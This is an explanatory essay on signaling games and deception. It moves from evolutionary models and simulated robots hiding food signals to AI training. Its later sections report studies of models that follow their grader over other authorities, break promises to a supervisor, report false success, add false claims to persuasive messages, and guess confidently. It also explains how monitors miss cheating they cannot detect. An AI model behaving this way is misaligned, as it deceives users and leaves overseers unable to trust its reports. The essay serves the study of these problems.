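Costs can prevent a signal from collapsing, but they also make it harder for a collapsed signal to recover. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports an example from Spence's model of education. The equilibrium where nobody buys a degree and employers ignore degrees is always stable under the replicator dynamics, because a lone worker who bought a degree would get nothing in return.

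Communication can recover in small populations even if the sender's and receiver's interests don't change. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the sender always prefers the act "high", while the receiver wants "high" only in the high state, which has a probability of 0.4. Every equilibrium is pooling, and the receiver always chooses "low". Yet a small population with rare mutations spends 57% of its time communicating perfectly and 19% at equilibrium.

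| Behavior | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, receiver always chooses "low" | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Honest signals, receiver follows them | 0.88 | 1 |
| Sender always gives the "high" signal, receiver follows it | 1 | 0.4 |

Senders and receivers each gain 0.4 when they move from pooling to honesty, while a sender who then starts lying gains only 0.12. In a small population, where chance determines which mutants take over, this difference makes a move to honesty much more likely than a move to lying. Lying does eventually take over, receivers stop listening, and the cycle repeats. The time spent communicating falls as the population grows, so this effect is unlikely to protect signals in a large population.

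### Signals that never settle

Large populations can also fail to reach equilibrium. For example, some soccer players glance to one side before a penalty kick, and goalkeepers try to guess the direction of the shot. If most kickers glance where they are going to shoot, keepers learn to dive that way. Kickers then gain by glancing the other way, keepers learn to dive the opposite way from the glance, and so on. At equilibrium the glance would carry no information, but kickers and keepers may keep adapting to each other and never reach it.

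Elliott Wagner found in 2012 that signals can carry information under the replicator dynamics even when sender and receiver have totally opposed interests. As Huttegger and colleagues describe the result, the game has no informative equilibrium, but the population moves chaotically, following fixed rules without ever settling down. As it moves, the amount of information the signals carry about the state varies.

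Communication survives here without any common interest, but the receivers don't profit from it in the long run. Under the replicator dynamics, each side's long-run average payoff is at least as high as any fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Keepers could always have ignored the glances, and kickers could always have glanced the same way, so neither side can average less than it would get from babbling. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can average more.

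The deception here is also more complete than at any equilibrium. Just after kickers reverse their habit, keepers have false beliefs about what a glance means, which counts as deception even under Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's definition. But keepers do better than average once they have caught up with the latest reversal, and over time their gains and losses cancel out.

The information in signals may also fall to a low level and stay there. This happened in a simulation described in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). Groups of ten simulated robots searched an arena for food and avoided poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light at no cost. Neural networks controlled the robots, and their 33 "genes" evolved for 500 generations.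 The best-fed 20% of robots in each generation provided the genes for the next. Mitri and colleagues repeated the process 20 times.

At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, blue light concentrated around it, and other robots learned to follow the light. Since only eight robots could feed at once, a robot that flashed near food attracted competitors, so selection favored robots that did not flash there. The information in the light, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply until about generation 46.

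The information in the robots' light never reached zero, and robots were still weakly attracted to blue light in generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by flashing. Selection against flashing therefore weakened until it only balanced the new flashing that mutations kept introducing. Nothing similar limited lying among the shepherd boys, because lying became harmless only after nobody was listening, and by then almost every boy was lying.

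These robots hid information rather than creating false beliefs. They flashed less near food than near poison, so a single robot's flash was, if anything, weak evidence against food. But so many more robots gathered at the food that their combined light still indicated its location. At the end of the experiment, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. A third avoided blue light, and slightly more than a third were attracted to it at least twice as strongly as the average.

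## What does this imply for AI systems whose training has settled?

The robots' signals changed because the best-fed robots supplied the next generation's genes. Developers of language models similarly reinforce behavior that scores well. After enough training, a model may settle on a way of answering that further updates would not change. Whether its answers can still deceive depends mostly on whether the people and programs receiving them have also adapted.

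### How training resembles selection

During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person, a program that runs tests, or another model grades them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In signaling-game terms, the model is the sender and its answer is the signal. The receiver is the grader during training and the user afterwards. The state is something the model has evidence about but the receiver doesn't, such as whether the model's code works.

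Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is its level in a particular answer, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The last term is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer, such as tone, because the same answer has the same tone whichever version of the model wrote it.

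Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hedged, and 60% of the confident ones and 40% of the hedged ones pass the grader's check. If an update multiplies the probability of passing answers by 1.1 and that of failing answers by 0.9, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 51%, even though the grader ignored tone. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, because the trait spreads through its correlation with what the grader rewards.

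In one experiment, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from "another person". The reward depended only on correctness. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the models learned to copy suggestions in training and kept doing so in the test.

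A model like this can also mislead the person who made the suggestion. Suppose the person is right half the time and believes that the model works out its answers independently, gets 90% of them right, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. When the model agrees, the person becomes 96% confident. If the model copies every suggestion, the suggestion still has only a 50% chance of being right.

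The Price equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, so it doesn't show that training ends up where evolution would. Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads according to its own payoff, but updating a model's parameters after one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, which can spread a habit to cases where it was never rewarded. It also isn't obvious what the competing strategies are. Soubki and colleagues treat the model's possible answers as the population, while Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to think of the competitors as computations inside the model that gain or lose influence over what it does. The earlier results about stable equilibria are therefore a guide to what training might produce, but they may not carry over.

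### When the grader does not adapt

A bigger difference is that usually only the model adapts. The grader stays the same through many updates, or developers replace it now and then. A settled model then plays a best response to its grader, but the grader need not respond well to the model. The proof that signals can't all lower the probability of the truth assumed a calibrated receiver, and nothing in this kind of training makes a grader calibrated.

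Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of its coding tasks and reports success or failure on each one. The grader reruns the tests behind some reports and accepts the rest unchecked. The model's reward is 1 for an accepted report of success, 0 for admitting failure, and −4 for a false report of success that the grader catches. If the grader checks 15% of reports, a false report of success earns 0.25 on average, so a settled model reports success every time. If the grader checks 25%, a false report loses 0.25 on average, so a settled model never makes one.

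With checks at 15%, the model's reports carry no information, yet the grader keeps accepting them. In the fable, the villagers would have stopped climbing the hill. The arrangement is stable because only the model adapts, and it would lose by admitting any failure. Nothing holds lying at a moderate level either, as buyers did in the watch market by checking more often when fakes became common. If developers raised the checking rate whenever they found false reports and lowered it when they found none, both sides would be adapting again, and lying would probably rise and fall as it does around a hybrid equilibrium.

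Real graders catch some kinds of cheating more easily than others, and this makes them less effective as training goes on. Suppose two kinds of cheating are equally common at first, and a monitor catches 90% of one and 10% of the other. It initially catches half of all cheating, but only 10% once penalties have eliminated the kind it catches easily. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that monitors can fail this way because penalizing what they detect reinforces whatever they miss. They instead let the model learn from detected cheating only in a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

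El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when the grader is an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between two competing messages without seeing the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages. The table shows results for the version of training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

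| Task and model | Extra wins against the untrained model, in percentage points | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

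False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. People may also prefer the pitches that this training produces. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases.

False claims probably contributed little to the higher win rates. After training, the win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose 5.9 points, while the share of false pitches rose only 0.3 points. Even if each additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. The pattern looks more like hitchhiking than selection for deceiving the audience, although the large rise in Qwen's false posts could involve both.

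The audience in El and Zou's experiments never learned, because it was the same model throughout and had no way to find out which pitches were false. Their results therefore show how a sender moves away from honesty when the receiver doesn't adapt, but not how much false advertising would survive among customers who had been disappointed before.

### Pleasing the grader or the user

Even a perfectly adapted grader wouldn't protect users whose interests differ from the grader's. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox, a closed test environment where an automated grader checks only whether the model completed the task. The grader rewards finishing the task even when a person would have wanted the model to stop.

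As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what was intended. Both earn the same reward, so training can't favor either, just as selection can't remove mutants that do as well as the natives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In one pair, the first copy's documents might say that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the developer's leadership prefers double ones, while the second copy's say the reverse. If the copies' behavior differs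 in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following its grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified that authority, though it did worse with the model trained to please users. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against every other authority. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the law, the results changed much less between versions.

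In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Version of the model | Broken promises if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | If it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The task requires the model to make the promise every time, so the promise is a pooled signal. A supervisor who knew that the late version broke 87% of its promises would ignore them. A supervisor who trusted them as much as promises usually deserve would be deceived even in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's narrow sense, because the supervisor would have a false belief about how this model behaves.

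The late version also shows why good behavior in training is weak evidence of good behavior afterward. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A user who saw only those runs would reasonably conclude that it keeps its word, but would be wrong about a setting in which the model expects a different reward. The general has the same problem with the disloyal spy who sends accurate first reports.

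These were unfinished models, and the released o3 went through safety training. The effect may also be far from universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an attempted replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found that training two models to cheat on coding tests strengthened grader-following in both, but by very different amounts. On one measure, the shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

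Variety in training may explain some of the difference. A habit that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when that kind comes up, while working out what the grader wants can be reinforced on every task. With 50 kinds of task, the general strategy could benefit from 50 times as many updates. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at first. Researchers from several laboratories have begun to make such arguments more rigorous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

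A model can deceive in the biologists' sense without having any concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well, from reward-hacking, in which it scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend. A well-known program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points hacked its reward without any concept of reward. Similarly, a model could learn to report success after every failure with no more understanding of its audience than a firefly has.

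Researchers have also put models that have finished training into signaling games. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) lets players in simple two-player games send each other messages in ordinary language before they act. It counts a model's false statement about its own plans as deception only if the model could earn more points by making it. That definition suits a player that chooses each message for its payoff in the current game. But a trained model's habits come from the rewards of earlier tasks, so it might misstate its plans even when this earns it nothing. The definition would exclude such a statement, though anyone who relied on it would be just as wrong.

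### Guessing with confidence

The most familiar misleading signal from a language model is a confident answer to a question it can't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model never gains by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained an invented fact.

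If a model's training had fully settled against a grader of this kind, it would answer every question. Its confident answers would then be a pooled signal, the same whether or not it knew the answer. Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions that it fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October 2026 the firm had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both rates are below the 100% expected of a model that has settled against right-or-wrong grading alone, so either other kinds of training must have discouraged guessing or the training stopped early.

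Suppose each model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one. Acting is then worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

| Per 100 questions | Guesses at a rate of 59% | Guesses at a rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Confident wrong answers | 29.5 | 2 |
| Chance that a confident answer is right | 63% | 96% |
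| User's gain from acting on every confident answer | −68 | 42 |
| Gain to a user who knows the model's rate | 0 | 42 |

The two models' confident answers may look identical. A user who has learned from a model like Gemini 4 Argon that confident answers are nearly always right, and then trusts a model like GPT-6.2 Astra just as much, loses 68 instead of gaining 42. The objection that adapted receivers already discount a signal therefore applies only to people who have adapted to the model they are using. Someone who has adapted to a different model is in the position of a naive receiver, even if their beliefs about that model are perfectly calibrated.

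Adaptation doesn't always remove the problem. Suppose a user knows that the first model guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. When it guesses, the user's probability that it doesn't know still falls from 50% to 37%, so the guess is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. It is also deceptive by Sobel's definition, because "I don't know" was available and would have been more informative.

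A confident guess may not be deceptive in Artiga and Paternotte's sense, because for them deception depends on why the behavior spread. A wrong answer can't fool a grader with an answer key. Guessing spreads under such a grader because some guesses are right, and users' false impressions are a side effect, as a heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood.

The case is different when the grader judges by appearances. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of people, and it learns the same preference. A model that sounds sure when it isn't then earns its reward by giving the grader a false impression, so the behavior is selected partly because it misleads. Many tests mix the two mechanisms by using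 a language model to compare answers with the key, and Kalai and colleagues note that it may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

Their proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the instructions say to answer only when more than a fraction $t$ confident, a wrong answer costs

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ then expects $c-(1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4, exactly what a wrong answer costs the user in the example. The grader's payoffs then match the user's, and a model that does well in training also serves the user.

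Kalai and colleagues concede that the right penalty depends on what the answer is for. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can learn different thresholds, so a doctor could ask for 99% confidence and someone writing a pub quiz for 50%. This solution is attractive, but it depends on how well the model can judge its own chances of being right, and a model that overestimated them would still guess too often.

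### Can informed users look after themselves?

One could reply that none of this is a problem for a user who knows how reliable a model is, because the harm comes from undisclosed reliability rather than from guessing itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical target is "management and disclosure, not elimination". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but nobody would want to use it.

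Users who get feedback can quickly learn how reliable a model is. Suppose someone doesn't know whether a model's confident answers are right 63% or 96% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. If they check five confident answers and find two wrong, they can be 96% sure that the rate is 63%. But this requires checking, and people tend to ask about things they can't easily check. A new version of the model may also guess at a different rate, so users would have to learn again.

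Published rates would spare users this work. In the example, a user who knows the 59% rate ignores the model and ends up with zero instead of a loss of 68. That supports the reply, but the user also loses the use of 50 right answers, and a model that admitted ignorance whenever it lacked an answer would have been worth 50. Disclosure prevents misplaced trust but doesn't restore the value that the guesses destroyed, just as mimicry lowers the value of a real mate's flash even to males who know the odds. If checking an answer reduces the payoff by 0.5, the user can recover some of that value by checking all 79.5 confident answers, for a net gain of about 10.

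Disclosure also creates a new opportunity for the developer. A released model follows a fixed policy, much like the prosecutor's public rule, and a developer who publishes its error rate is close to a sender with full commitment. A developer who wants users to act on as many answers as possible would have the model guess on a quarter of the questions it can't answer. The model would then give 12.5 wrong answers for every 50 right ones, so a confident answer would be right exactly 80% of the time. Informed users would be just willing to act on all 62.5 answers, but their gains and losses would cancel out. They would be no better off than without the model, even though they knew everything relevant about its reliability.

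Competition could solve this if users compare published rates, since the model with a 4% rate gives them 42. *Alignment by Socialization* observes that users already select models to some extent when they give the next job to the one that completed the last. If they choose by reliability, developers have a reason to reduce guessing, and the slow cycle of releases, complaints and retraining becomes more like a game in which both sides adapt. If they choose by how impressive an answer looks, selection favors guessing. The participants who preferred the trained model's sales pitches had no way to tell whether the claims in them were true.

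A single published rate may also be too coarse, as with the adviser whose small recommendations were sound and whose large ones weren't. Suppose that 57 of 60 confident answers about well-known topics are right, but only 6 of 40 about obscure topics are. The overall rate is 63%, and a user who knows only this does best to ignore all 100 answers. A user who knows both rates gains 45 by acting only on the answers about well-known topics.
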